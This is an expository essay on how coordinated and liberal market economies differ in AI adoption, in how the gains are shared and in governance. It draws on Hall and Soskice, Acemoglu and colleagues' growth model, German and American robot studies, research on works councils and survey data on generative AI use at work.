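# How national economic institutions shape who gains from AI and who governs it

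## Coordinated and liberal market economies, and what each is expected to do with AI

Rich market economies differ in how they set pay, train workers, finance companies and regulate dismissals. Political economists usually sort them into two groups. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany, Austria and the Nordic countries, firms rely heavily on associations, long-term ties and negotiated agreements to solve shared problems. In liberal market economies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, they rely mainly on competitive markets and contracts.

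This distinction may help explain differences in how countries use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Firms in Munich and Chicago can buy much the same software. If firms in one place adopt it sooner, if workers there receive more of the gains or have more say over its use, or if the government regulates its dangers differently, national institutions are an obvious possible cause. So are differences in income, the mix of industries and the size of firms.

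The distinction took its present form in 2001, when Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* put the firm at the centre of the comparison. A firm needs skilled workers, investors, suppliers and the goodwill of its staff, and in each relationship the other side may take advantage of it. Hall and Soskice group the resulting difficulties into five coordination problems. Liberal economies solve them with markets and managerial command. Coordinated economies use both, but also have bodies through which firms exchange information, monitor each other and punish those that break agreements.

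### The five problems and how they hang together

In industrial relations, the first area on the list, firms must settle wages and working conditions. German unions and employers' associations negotiate these for a whole industry, usually following the settlement reached in engineering, so people with equal skills earn much the same at every firm. American firms mostly deal with workers one by one, and managers have wide freedom to hire and fire.

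Training is hard to organise because a company that pays for an apprentice may lose her to a rival that paid nothing. German employer associations press large firms to take apprentices, monitor whether they do, and negotiate the skill categories. Industry-wide wages also make it hard for rivals to lure trained workers away with higher pay. American firms have no such assurance that the workers they train will stay, so they leave most vocational teaching to schools and colleges, which concentrate on general skills that any employer can use.

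Corporate governance gives investors ways to check that their money is safe. German investors learn about a company from the inside, through cross-shareholdings, close suppliers and industry associations, so they can tolerate a bad year and provide what economists call patient capital. Dispersed American shareholders judge a company by its published earnings, and a firm whose share price falls may face a hostile takeover.

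Relations between firms matter mainly because they affect how new technology spreads. In Germany it spreads through joint research and common technical standards, while in the United States it spreads when engineers change jobs, or through licences and acquisitions. Until 1984, American companies that collaborated closely on research risked being sued for triple damages under antitrust law.

Last, a firm needs the cooperation of its employees, who know things about production that managers do not and can withhold that knowledge. German employees elect a works council, which is separate from the union and has legal rights against the employer. They also have representatives on the supervisory board. An American chief executive can usually decide alone.

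These solutions support one another, which Hall and Soskice call institutional complementarity because one institution works better when another is present. When a German machine builder's orders collapse for a year, for example, its investors do not judge it by that year's profit, so it can keep its skilled workers. Workers who expect to stay have reason to learn the details of the firm's products, even though that knowledge would be worth little elsewhere. They use it to make small improvements, customers pay for the quality, and the investors eventually get their return. Without patient capital, the firm would have to cut staff to protect its earnings, and workers who foresaw this would put their effort into skills they could take with them. An American firm in the same slump lays people off and hires again later, which also works tolerably well because its workers have general skills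 that other employers can use.

Hall and Soskice find some evidence of this in Knetter's 1989 data on exchange rates. When a stronger currency made exports more expensive, British firms tended to pass the increase on to customers and protect their profits, while German firms held their prices and accepted lower returns to keep their market share.

### Which countries belong where

Hall and Soskice classify six of the large members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, as liberal: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland. They classify ten as coordinated: Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria. Two rough indicators, stock market size and employment protection (the legal rules and costs that apply when an employer dismisses workers), separate the groups fairly well. Liberal economies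 have large stock markets and weak employment protection.

France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey fall in neither group. Hall and Soskice suggest that they may form a "Mediterranean" type, in which a history of state intervention left some coordination in finance but more liberal arrangements in labour relations. In France, many heads of large companies attended a few elite schools and worked in the civil service. They have close ties to the state and weak ones to the rest of their own company, so they tend to turn to the government where a German manager would turn to an association.

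Japan is on the coordinated list, but its firms cooperate within families of companies (*keiretsu*) that cut across industries, and compete sharply with rivals in their own industry. Firms share training and technology within the family. Large Japanese firms have also developed enterprise unions, each of which organises and bargains within one company. Hall and Soskice mention South Korea as another group-based economy but don't place it on either list. The difference from Germany matters a great deal for who gains from AI, because a bargain inside one company can share a windfall generously with its staff and leave the workers at its suppliers with nothing.

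Even Denmark is a less typical coordinated market economy than its place on the list suggests. Danish employers can dismiss people easily, while the state pays generous unemployment benefits and supports retraining, a combination called flexicurity. Campbell and Pedersen (2007) treat Denmark as a hybrid and find that its social and economic performance generally matched or exceeded that of Sweden, Germany and the United States. This finding counts against the prediction that countries with mixed institutions perform worse than those with pure ones.

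### Four predictions

Hall and Soskice wrote two decades before chatbots, so any prediction about AI extends their argument to a technology they did not discuss. They expect liberal economies to be better at radical innovation, which creates new products or transforms production processes, and coordinated economies to be better at incremental innovation, which improves existing products and processes in small steps. As evidence, they compare German and American patents in thirty technology classes for 1983–84 and 1993–94. Germany specialised in fields such as machine tools, engines and transport, the United States specialised in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications, and each country tended to specialise where the other did not. The comparison covers only one country of each type, and the American result may owe as much to the country's size or universities as to its liberal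 institutions.

By this logic, liberal economies should build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their firms should also adopt them faster, because a chief executive can order the change, hire specialists and dismiss them if the project fails. Hall and Soskice also expect firms in liberal economies to favour assets they can switch from one purpose to another, such as multi-purpose technologies. A chatbot that can both draft letters and write code fits that description. Coordinated economies should start later, because more people have to agree, and do best where AI refines an existing product or process.

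Friel (2024), in *The Future of Work in Diverse Economic Systems*, proposes another mechanism, in which the five institutions influence how far firms standardise tasks, so the future of work should differ between the United States, Germany and Brazil. A job made up of standard steps is presumably easier to automate than one that depends on a skilled worker's discretion. Badawi and Majzoub (2027), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the whole scheme to AI. As expected, they report rapid breakthroughs and disruption in liberal economies, and gradual integration with stronger worker protection in coordinated ones. But a contrast between whole types of economy is weak evidence for the effect of institutions, because the economies also differ in other ways. Measured gaps in AI adoption among workers or firms are a better test.

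Coordinated economies are expected to spread the gains from AI more evenly than liberal ones. Many of them have high bargaining coverage, meaning that collective agreements set the pay and conditions of a large share of employees, whether or not they belong to a union. In liberal economies, more of the gains are expected to go to people with scarce skills, shareholders, and managers whose pay depends on the share price. Figures from the late 1980s and early 1990s in Hall and Soskice's chapter show that coordinated economies already had more equal incomes and shorter working hours, while liberal ones had a larger share of adults in paid work.

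Industry-wide bargaining complicates this prediction. If every firm pays the same scale, a company that uses AI better than its competitors keeps the extra profit, unless a company-level agreement or taxes take part of it. Coordinated bargaining could therefore narrow pay gaps between workers while leaving the owners of the most successful firms with more.

**Worker voice** is any channel through which employees influence decisions at work, from a right to information to a veto. The clearest prediction is that workers will have more say over AI in coordinated economies than in liberal ones. German works councils have considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions, while employers in liberal economies don't have to set up any such body. Workers there have a say over AI only where a union is strong enough to win one.

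**Safety regulation.** Hall and Soskice expect a government to support new international rules only when the rules preserve the institutions that give its firms a competitive advantage. They read Britain's opt-out from the European Union's social charter as a defence of its liberal labour market. They also argue that a coordinated economy can pass a framework law and let business associations work out the details, because firms trust their associations with confidential information and the associations are strong enough to punish a government that breaks its word. Liberal economies mostly lack such associations and should prefer rules that work through markets, or fewer rules. For AI, this would mean negotiated technical standards in coordinated economies and disclosure duties or liability in court in liberal ones. Neither approach is necessarily stricter. A German government could back tight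 rules on AI in the workplace, where its firms are already used to consultation, and still resist rules on AI models that it thought would hurt German industry.

The theory gives reasons to expect job security both to help and to hinder AI adoption. Hall and Soskice argue that secure workers will risk suggesting changes that could alter their own jobs, and have reason to learn new methods at a firm where they expect to stay. In the same chapter, they also argue that strong worker representation makes radical reorganisation harder, since everyone affected weighs the consequences, and that long tenures leave few openings for outside specialists. A reasonable guess is that security helps when AI changes how people do a job they will keep, and hinders when AI removes the job or requires skills that nobody at the firm has. This distinction is not part of the theory, but without it both fast and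 slow adoption in Germany would count as confirmation.

### How a gain reaches people

When an AI system lets a firm produce more with the same staff, wages are only one way people may receive the gain.

| Channel | What people receive | What tends to widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Higher wages, for one occupation or a whole industry | Scarce skills; high bargaining coverage |
| Job security | Retraining or another post in place of dismissal | Employment protection; works councils; patient capital |
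| Shorter hours | More free time at the same pay | Collective agreements on working time |
| Profit shares | A bonus that rises with the company's results | Bargaining inside the company, as with enterprise unions |
| Prices | Cheaper or better goods and services | Competition between sellers |
| Taxes and transfers | Benefits and public services | A broad tax base and a generous welfare state |
| Share ownership | Dividends and higher share prices | Large stock markets; funded pensions; staff shares |

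The labour share, the fraction of income paid to workers, measures only some of the ways gains from AI reach people. It leaves out job guarantees and lower prices. If wages stay flat after AI arrives, a country may have passed on the gains through other channels, or it may have had none to pass on. A German wage agreement applies only within Germany, while lower prices, dividends and the technology itself easily cross borders.

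### Leaders, followers and borrowed technology

Hall and Soskice compare countries as if each chose its institutions independently. In *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017) argue that these choices depend on each other, and that some countries can share income more equally because another country does not.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, every country j has a stock of technical know-how, N_j, and its entrepreneurs decide whether to make an effort to innovate. An entrepreneur succeeds with probability q₁ if they make the effort and with a lower probability, q₀, if they don't. Because nobody else can observe this decision, a country can encourage effort only by letting successful entrepreneurs earn more than unsuccessful ones. Entrepreneurs make the effort once the ratio of the higher income to the lower reaches a threshold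 A, which is greater than one. Acemoglu and colleagues call this reward structure "cutthroat". The "cuddly" alternative insures entrepreneurs against failure by giving both groups the same income. They then make no effort, so innovation continues at the slower pace set by q₀.

New ideas also build on ideas from abroad. Let N be the world technology frontier, which in the simplest version is the know-how of the most advanced country. A country's know-how then grows at the rate

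g × (N / N_j)^φ

where g equals g_c under cutthroat rewards and a smaller number, g_o, under cuddly ones. The exponent φ measures how much countries behind the frontier learn from it. For the leader, N and N_j are the same, so it grows at exactly g.

If the leader switches to cuddly rewards, its growth drops permanently from g_c to g_o, and every other country's growth eventually drops too. A follower that makes the same switch also falls further behind at first. But as the gap widens, it has more know-how to borrow, the term in brackets rises, and its growth recovers until it matches the leader's again. Setting g_o × (N / N_j)^φ equal to g_c shows that the follower's know-how and income settle at (g_o / g_c)^(1/φ) times the leader's. Steep rewards therefore give the leader permanently faster growth, but give a follower only a higher level of income. The leader will accept the insecurity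 that comes with steep rewards if the growth at stake is large enough, while followers will reject it if their people dislike risk enough.

Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to the growth of twenty OECD countries relative to the United States between 1970 and 2005. They set g_c at 2.1 percent a year and estimated g_o / g_c at 0.82 and φ at 0.51. At these values the lopsided outcome arises, and a cuddly follower settles at about 68 percent of the leader's income. Its citizens can still be better off by the model's measure of welfare, because they carry less risk, as long as the country did not start too far behind. A country that starts far behind does best to begin with cutthroat rewards and soften them later. Acemoglu and colleagues see a similar pattern in South Korea and Taiwan.

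Politics can determine which country takes which role. If two countries have equal technology but one has a labour movement strong enough to keep the income ratio below A, that country cannot become the cutthroat leader. The other country must therefore take that role, and the country with the labour movement ends up better off.

Acemoglu and colleagues use the drug industry as evidence. The United States lacks the price controls that other OECD countries have, and American drug companies spent 21.8 percent of their sales on research in 2006, compared with 10.4 percent for German companies and 11.1 percent for Swedish ones. But British companies spent 23.1 percent despite price controls, and the American ratio was as low as 8 percent in some other years. Acemoglu and colleagues call their ideas speculative, and the drug figures add little support.

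Most leading AI developers outside China are American. If the model is right, Germany and Denmark can benefit without copying American rewards for innovation. They can insure their people, borrow the technology and grow at the same rate as the United States, from a somewhat lower level of income. The United States has less freedom to soften its rewards because doing so would slow technological progress everywhere. A second leader close behind would give it more freedom, which is one reason China's position matters to the argument.

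Followers' incomes relative to the leader's depend on φ. If developers kept their methods secret, or governments restricted access to the best models, less would spill over. Halving φ with the other parameters unchanged would lower a follower's long-run income from 68 to about 46 percent of the leader's. The model also leaves out international trade, so every innovator sells only at home. Real AI companies charge foreign customers, so when a German office uses an American firm's AI, part of the gain goes to that firm's shareholders.

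In the model, inequality among entrepreneurs drives innovation. Acemoglu and colleagues state that they do not mean greater inequality overall or a missing safety net at the bottom. The model does not require a technological leader to have weak unions or meagre unemployment benefits, so it would be a mistake to read it as a defence of American labour law.

### Rival explanations and the shortage of countries

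Thelen (2014), in *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity*, disputes an assumption shared by Hall and Soskice's defenders and many of their critics, that protecting the old institutions of coordination is the way to protect equality. She scores countries separately on coordination and solidarity. The coordination score covers the power of employers' associations and the coordination of wages and labour relations. The solidarity score covers bargaining coverage, involuntary part-time work and youth unemployment. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, Germany and Japan stayed about as coordinated but became much more divided between protected and unprotected workers. Denmark and Sweden liberalised in several respects and remained highly equal.

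In an interview with *Juncture*, the journal of the British think tank IPPR, Thelen describes three paths. The United States and Britain deregulated. Germany and Japan went through dualisation, in which unions and managers in the core industries cooperated more closely than ever while flexible and poorly protected work grew around them. The Scandinavian countries, and in a different way the Netherlands, made their labour markets more flexible, but the state supported the people at risk, above all through training at any age. Her example of good intentions going wrong is the German apprenticeship. Employers and unions together raised its quality, which also raised its cost, and small firms dropped out. The remaining firms could pick the best applicants, and young people from poorer and immigrant families lost out.

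A job guarantee at a large German manufacturer may be real but offer little protection to agency workers or subcontracted call-centre agents, whose tasks AI may take over first. Denmark might cope well with AI even though its employers can dismiss people easily, provided its public retraining works.

Other rival explanations do not involve institutions. One is income, since richer countries can spend more on new technology, but average income differs little between the two groups. In Hall and Soskice's figures for 1985–97, income per head averaged $16,890 in liberal economies and $17,902 in coordinated ones, after adjustment for purchasing power. Incomes varied far more within each group, from $12,830 in Ireland to $22,862 in the United States among liberal economies, and from $15,619 in Finland to $21,398 in Switzerland among coordinated ones. Income is therefore unlikely to explain a difference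 between the group averages, but it could easily explain one between the United States and Germany.

Industry mix is harder to adjust for. A country with many software and finance companies will probably use more AI than a country of machine builders, whatever its labour law. Researchers usually handle this by comparing countries industry by industry. But if Hall and Soskice are right, Germany has so many machine builders partly because of its institutions, so this adjustment removes some of the effect being measured. Without the adjustment, the comparison credits institutions with differences that may come from geography or history. Firm size raises the same problem, since large companies can spread the fixed cost of a new system over more staff, and rules on finance and employment influence how large companies become. It is therefore best to report the gap both with and without these adjustments.

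Only sixteen countries fall clearly into one group or the other. If each of the five problems had one liberal and one coordinated solution, there would be thirty-two possible combinations, and complementarity implies that most of them should be rare or empty. The more accurate the theory is, the harder it is to tell which institution caused an outcome, because the institutions occur together. Germany has patient capital, works councils and industry-wide wage-setting, while the United States lacks all three, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects of each.

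Hybrids such as Denmark, where dismissal is easy but unions are strong, help separate the effects of the two. Comparing German workplaces with and without a works council, or the same job in several countries, can also isolate the effect of one institution, but it cannot show how a country's institutions work in combination. And if Acemoglu and colleagues are even roughly right, the sixteen countries are not independent cases, because what happens in a Danish office depends partly on the rewards that the United States offers its innovators.

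## Industrial robots in Germany and the United States

Factories began using industrial robots decades before offices began using chatbots, so economists have had time to follow the people who worked alongside the robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts a machine as a robot if it runs without an operator and technicians can reprogram it for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. This definition excludes lifts and looms. Most AI systems take over other kinds of work, but employers face a similar choice about people whose tasks a machine can now do.

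The two best-known regional studies reach different results. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that robots reduced employment and wages in the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to Germany and found no effect on total employment. Yet in 2014 Germany had 7.6 robots per thousand workers and the United States had 1.6, according to *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the German study. If robots had the same effect in both countries, German workers should have lost more jobs.

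### How to measure a region's exposure

The Federation surveys robot suppliers and publishes the number of robots by country and industry, but not by region. Both studies therefore predict how many robots each region gained from the industries it had at the start. Dauth and colleagues calculate the exposure of region r as

exposure_r = Σ_j (emp_jr / emp_r) × (Δrobots_j / emp_j)

Δrobots_j is the national increase in robots in industry j, and emp_j is that industry's national workforce in the starting year. The industry employs emp_jr people in region r, out of a regional workforce of emp_r. The first fraction is the industry's share of local jobs, and the second is the number of robots it added per worker nationwide. The German study multiplies the two fractions and adds up the results for 25 industries, and the American study does the same for 19. Both express the total per thousand workers.

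Suppose carmakers nationwide add 100 robots per thousand workers and food producers add 5. A town with 20 percent of its workers in car plants and 10 percent in food production has an exposure of 0.20 × 100 + 0.10 × 5, or 20.5 extra robots per thousand workers. A town with 2 percent in car plants and 10 percent in food production has an exposure of 2.5. The formula assumes that car plants in both towns add robots at the national rate. German carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014. The most exposed regions were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. The average region had an exposure of 4.6.

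The researchers then compare changes in jobs and pay between more and less exposed regions. They allow for the age and education of the workforce, the broad mix of industries, foreign trade and investment in computers. Companies may also buy robots because demand for their products is changing, which would affect jobs anyway. To reduce this problem, both studies use the growth of robots in the same industries in other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that comes from improvements in robots. A slump that hit carmakers in every rich country at once would still distort the results.

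This method compares exposed regions with other regions, so a national figure requires further assumptions. In an earlier version of the American study, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated that each extra robot reduced employment in its area by 6.2 workers compared with less exposed areas. Robots also make goods cheaper for buyers elsewhere, and when they accounted for this trade, their estimate of the national loss was 5.6 workers per robot. The estimate fell to 3 when they counted only the losses in the industries that used the most robots.

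### Jobs, wages and the labour share

According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, robots displace people from tasks but also lower costs, which can raise demand for labour in other tasks and industries. In the United States, displacement had the larger effect. In the 2020 version of their paper, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. MIT Sloan, the business school of Acemoglu's university, puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. In the 2017 version, they found the largest losses in manufacturing, in routine manual jobs and among people without a college education, with no offsetting gains in any occupation or education group.

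In Germany, each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs, but the rest of the local economy gained about 2. Nearly nine-tenths of this gain came in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Average wages barely changed, with a small fall in manufacturing and a small rise elsewhere. These estimates are imprecise, and by the stricter of the two methods Dauth and colleagues use to calculate margins of error, the true effects on manufacturing jobs and service jobs could each be zero.

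The American study covers 1990 to 2007 and the German one 1994 to 2014, but the difference in periods does not explain the gap. When Dauth and colleagues stop at 2007, the estimated German manufacturing loss is less than a third of the estimate for the full period.

The evidence on the labour share is weaker. In the 2017 version, Dauth and colleagues found that robots raised output per worker but not average wages, so owners received most of the gain and the labour share fell. *Adjusting to Robots*, a set of slides by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018), also lists a falling labour share, along with falling wages. The 2021 article doesn't estimate the labour share and finds that robots hardly affected the average worker's earnings. If the earlier estimate is right, German institutions helped keep people in work but didn't get them much of the extra output. The American estimates above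 cover only jobs and wages, so they don't show whether American owners did better than German ones.

### Who lost the factory jobs

German factories shed few existing staff because of robots. Dauth and colleagues followed about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994 over the next twenty years. People in an industry heavily exposed to robots (75th percentile) spent 171 more days with their original employer than similar people in a lightly exposed one (25th percentile).

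Many of the workers who stayed with their employer changed jobs inside the plant. In the regional data, about three-quarters of the increase in staying came from workers who moved to a different occupation, and the new occupations tended to pay more and involve less routine work. Total earnings over the twenty years differed by less than a tenth of one year's pay, too little to distinguish from zero. But machine operators in the heavily exposed industry lost about 41 percent of a year's pay over the period, and people who had to leave their employer generally did worse than those who stayed.

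Young people accounted for more of the loss in manufacturing employment. The table splits the change in manufacturing employment between groups, for all regions and for regions where union membership in 1993 was above or below the median. Each figure is the percentage change in a region's manufacturing employment for each additional robot per thousand workers.

| Where the change came from | All regions | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
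|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers who stayed at their 1994 plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Manufacturing workers who moved to another factory | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who entered the labour market after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| People from other sectors, other regions or without work | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

New entrants account for just over half of the total loss. Service companies in exposed regions took on more young people, so fewer factory openings did not necessarily mean fewer jobs for young people overall. A larger share of them also went to university, and a smaller share completed an apprenticeship. Robots may therefore have weakened the German training system at the entry level without displacing experienced workers.

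Regions with weaker unions lost about three times as many manufacturing jobs per robot as regions with stronger unions. Robots increased the number of existing staff who stayed at their plant in both, but the increase was twice as large where unions were stronger, which suggests that employers did not keep people purely by choice. More surprisingly, new entrants also lost less where unions were stronger. Dauth and colleagues conclude that Germany's protection of existing workers shifted the burden to the young, but this comparison gives no sign that stronger unions increased that burden.

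The margins of error are wide enough that the two totals may not really differ. Simpler regressions in the online appendix, which don't use foreign robot growth, give a similar split of −0.22 and −0.70. Dauth and colleagues do not treat the split as proof that unions caused the difference, because strongly unionised regions may differ in other ways.

### Plants with and without works councils

*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a single institution, the works council, by comparing plants within Germany. Employees of any plant with at least five permanent staff may elect a council, but only if someone takes the initiative. In 2015, 41 percent of German workers had one. The share was 9 percent in plants with up to 50 employees and 89 percent in those with more than 500.

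An employer must consult the council about new technology. The council can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it. It also has codetermination rights, which means that management needs its agreement on matters such as working hours and monitoring. It cannot bargain directly over wages, but it can influence the pay grade an employer assigns to a worker.

Findeisen and colleagues used an annual survey of about 15,000 workplaces to find plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They looked up the plants' workers in social security records. To exclude people hired to run the robots, they kept only production workers who had been at the plant for at least two years.

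They matched each of these workers with a similar one at a plant that had never used robots. The two workers had the same sex, nationality, type of contract, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay and experience. Their plants were similar in size, and either both had a council or neither did. The final sample contained 17,721 people in 718 plants.

For each pair, the researchers tracked how the two careers diverged after the robots arrived. They averaged this difference separately for plants with councils and plants without, and subtracted one average from the other:

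effect of a council = (robots − no robots, with a council) − (robots − no robots, without a council)

The subtraction removes any constant advantage of working at a plant with a council, such as generally safer jobs.

Within three years, about 12 percent of workers had left their original plant. In plants with councils, those exposed to robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed than their matches. In plants without councils, robots did not improve retention, and workers' chance of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 percentage point.

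Workers aged 55 and over gained most from a council, which raised their chance of having any job by about 2 percentage points. At that age, losing a job often means staying out of work, while younger workers who left usually found another job.

Councils made no difference to average pay. For people in routine manual jobs, however, pay was about 3.5 percent higher with a council, because robots led to pay cuts only in plants without one. The estimate for older workers is similar but less precise. Pay can fall when employers move people to less skilled jobs, according to *Technologisation*, a summary by ZEW, the Mannheim research institute that published the study. In a shorter article later in 2025, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited the earnings gains of staff outside production, which kept automation from widening pay gaps.

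This is a better outcome for vulnerable workers than the bargain Dauth and colleagues (2017) suspected, in which unions and councils accepted lower wages in return for job security. But the plants in the newer study were only starting to automate, and councils may find it easier to protect everyone when there are few robots. These plants had 3.5 robots each on average in 2018, compared with 44 in plants that already used robots in 2014.

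Plants with councils also trained more people. Before the robots arrived, the share of staff in training was about 5 percentage points higher than in similar plants without councils. The gap widened to about 15 points around the time of adoption and then shrank to 7. Secure workers have more reason to learn skills useful only at their own plant, as Hall and Soskice's theory predicts.

Plants with and without works councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but those with councils chose different models. Their share of robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Fenced robots are large, versatile and productive, while cheaper robots are often designed to work beside people. After the plants adopted robots, the gap in output per worker between the two groups grew from about 12 percent to about 30 percent.

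Total employment was similar in the two groups, but outsiders lost some job opportunities. Around the time of adoption, plants with councils hired about seven fewer people in the first half of the year and filled more of their posts with existing employees. *Unions and Automation Risk*, another study of individual workplaces, found a similar pattern with unions. Automation could lead employers to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but not where a union was present.

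### When a council makes no difference

The effect on retention disappears where replacement workers are scarce. Suppose a robot takes over most of a machine operator's work, but the plant still needs someone to set up and maintain the line. It can retrain her, or dismiss her and recruit someone who already has the skills. If plenty of qualified people are looking for work, recruiting is cheap and the manager may prefer to replace her. A council that can delay or block the dismissal then makes her more likely to stay. If few are looking, the search may take months and a new recruit may demand higher pay, so the manager wants to keep her even without a council.

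Findeisen and colleagues tested this using the number of vacancies per job seeker in each plant's region and occupations. Councils increased retention in the quarter of plants where labour was most abundant, but not in the rest. The difference was smaller when the researchers divided the plants into halves instead. A German council is therefore most useful to workers in a slump, when their employer could easily do without them. While labour is scarce, American workers might get similar security from the market.

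### A marginal robot and a better one

A firm that ignores what happens to dismissed workers will buy any robot that is even slightly profitable. Some of these robots are what economists call "so-so" technologies, which displace many workers but raise productivity only a little. If a works council makes the firm bear part of the cost of displacement, the least profitable robots are no longer worth buying.

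In a hypothetical example, a plant is considering robots for two production lines. On each line, the robots would displace four workers, who would each lose €30,000 through unemployment and lower pay. If the plant has a council, the firm has to cover half of that loss through retraining and compensation.

| Over the robot's lifetime | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wage savings and extra output | €430,000 | €750,000 |
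| Cost of the robot | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| Profit if the firm ignores displacement | €30,000 | €150,000 |
| Half of the workers' losses | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Profit if the firm pays that half | −€30,000 | €90,000 |

The firm buys both robots if it has no council, but only robot B if it has one. Rejecting robot A makes sense for the firm and its workers together, because it would earn €30,000 and cost the workers €120,000. Robot B earns €150,000, which is enough to compensate them in full. The average robot will also look more productive in plants with councils, because those plants reject the less productive ones.

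Robot A stops being profitable once the firm bears more than a quarter of the workers' losses. But if delays and compensation cost the firm more than €150,000, it would reject robot B too. That would save the workers €120,000 but lose the firm €150,000 in profit, leaving them €30,000 worse off together.

The example also predicts that plants with councils will buy fewer robots, and Findeisen and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Perhaps councils lead firms to replace a poor robot with a better one, but the evidence is also too weak to rule out a real reduction. Only about 1.6 percent of the plants in this comparison adopted robots for the first time. The estimated effect of a council was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of more than 1 point to a small rise.

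### Digital equipment and the choice to have a council

Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018) found in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* that plants with works councils had significantly less digital equipment than similar plants without them. They used the 2016 round of the same workplace survey, which asked about digital technology in general, including robots, networked factories, data analysis, cloud services and online platforms. They weighted the plants without councils so that, on average, these resembled the plants with councils. Among plants where many people did physically demanding work, however, those with councils had more digital equipment.

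This exception may reconcile the two studies. A robot that lifts car doors spares workers heavy lifting, which gives a works council a reason to welcome it. Software that records what each employee does doesn't reduce physical strain, and it raises fears about privacy. Much workplace AI is more like this software than like the robot. The favourable evidence on robots may therefore be a poor guide to how councils respond to AI, which many of them now negotiate over.

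Neither study can assign councils to plants at random. Genz and colleagues point out that employees may elect one because they have heard that management plans to restructure or invest in new technology. Researchers comparing plants could then attribute changes to the council that would have happened without it. Plants with councils are also larger, more productive and better paying.

Findeisen and colleagues partly address this problem. Their results on retention hold when they allow large and small plants to follow different trends. The results also hold when they account for investment in buildings or computers at the time of adoption, though the estimates become less precise. But good managers might both get along with a council and find new work for their staff when robots arrive, and the subtraction would then wrongly count the managers' effect as the council's.

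The findings on robot quality, training and productivity rest on weaker evidence. They come from direct comparisons between plants with and without councils, and the robot quality finding covers only 187 plants. Findeisen and colleagues present them as descriptive patterns, not as effects of councils. The evidence that councils protect existing workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make automation more productive.

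### Exports and robot makers

Total employment fell in the United States but held up in Germany because services grew there. Councils would not explain this contrast even if they caused every difference between these plants, because they changed who worked at a plant but not how many people did.

Nearly all of that growth came with robots in the car industry. Dauth and colleagues estimate that one more car-industry robot per thousand workers increased employment outside manufacturing by 0.71 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for a robot in any other industry, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the reason is trade, because a carmaker that cuts its costs can sell more cars abroad and then buys more services from local companies. The results change little when they adjust for net exports to China and Eastern Europe, but this adjustment cannot remove the advantage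 of selling to the whole world.

Germany also relies more on manufacturing than the United States does. About a quarter of its workers were in manufacturing in 2014, compared with less than 9 percent of American workers. German companies such as Kuka also make robots, so when factories elsewhere automate, some of the work goes to German engineers. Hall and Soskice would argue that German institutions helped build these industries. If so, the institutions did affect total employment, but by shaping what Germany sells rather than by protecting workers when factories install robots.

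Japan fits both explanations. Findeisen and colleagues report that Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found that robots increased employment there between 1978 and 2017, the opposite of the American result. Japan is on Hall and Soskice's list of coordinated economies, but it is also a major car exporter, and eight of the world's ten largest robot makers were Japanese in the ranking that Dauth and colleagues (2017) cite. A coordinated economy that imports its robots and exports few cars would be a better test.

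## Use of generative AI at work in the United States and Europe

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, allows a fairer comparison between countries than robots do, because offices of every kind have some use for it. German carmakers had reasons to buy robots that had little to do with German labour law. In early 2026 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, so price can explain little of the difference in use.

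In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed about 5,000 people per country in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. All respondents had worked in the previous week. A commercial company recruited them online, so they are not a random sample, but the researchers set quotas for age, sex, education, income and region, and weighted the answers to match official labour force surveys.

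After giving a short definition with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording follows a question about computers from US government surveys between 1984 and 2003. They treat their figures as a lower bound because some people may not count reading an AI summary above search results as using AI.

### What workers report

In early 2026, 43.0 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3 percent in Britain and 25.6 percent in Italy. The Silicon Continent blog post *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* puts France at 28 percent and ranks Sweden and the Netherlands above Germany. The average for these six European countries was 32 percent, which implies an average of about 34 percent across Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany.

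The gap in hours is wider. Americans spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Use also grew faster in the United States, rising 3.6 percentage points between the two rounds, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

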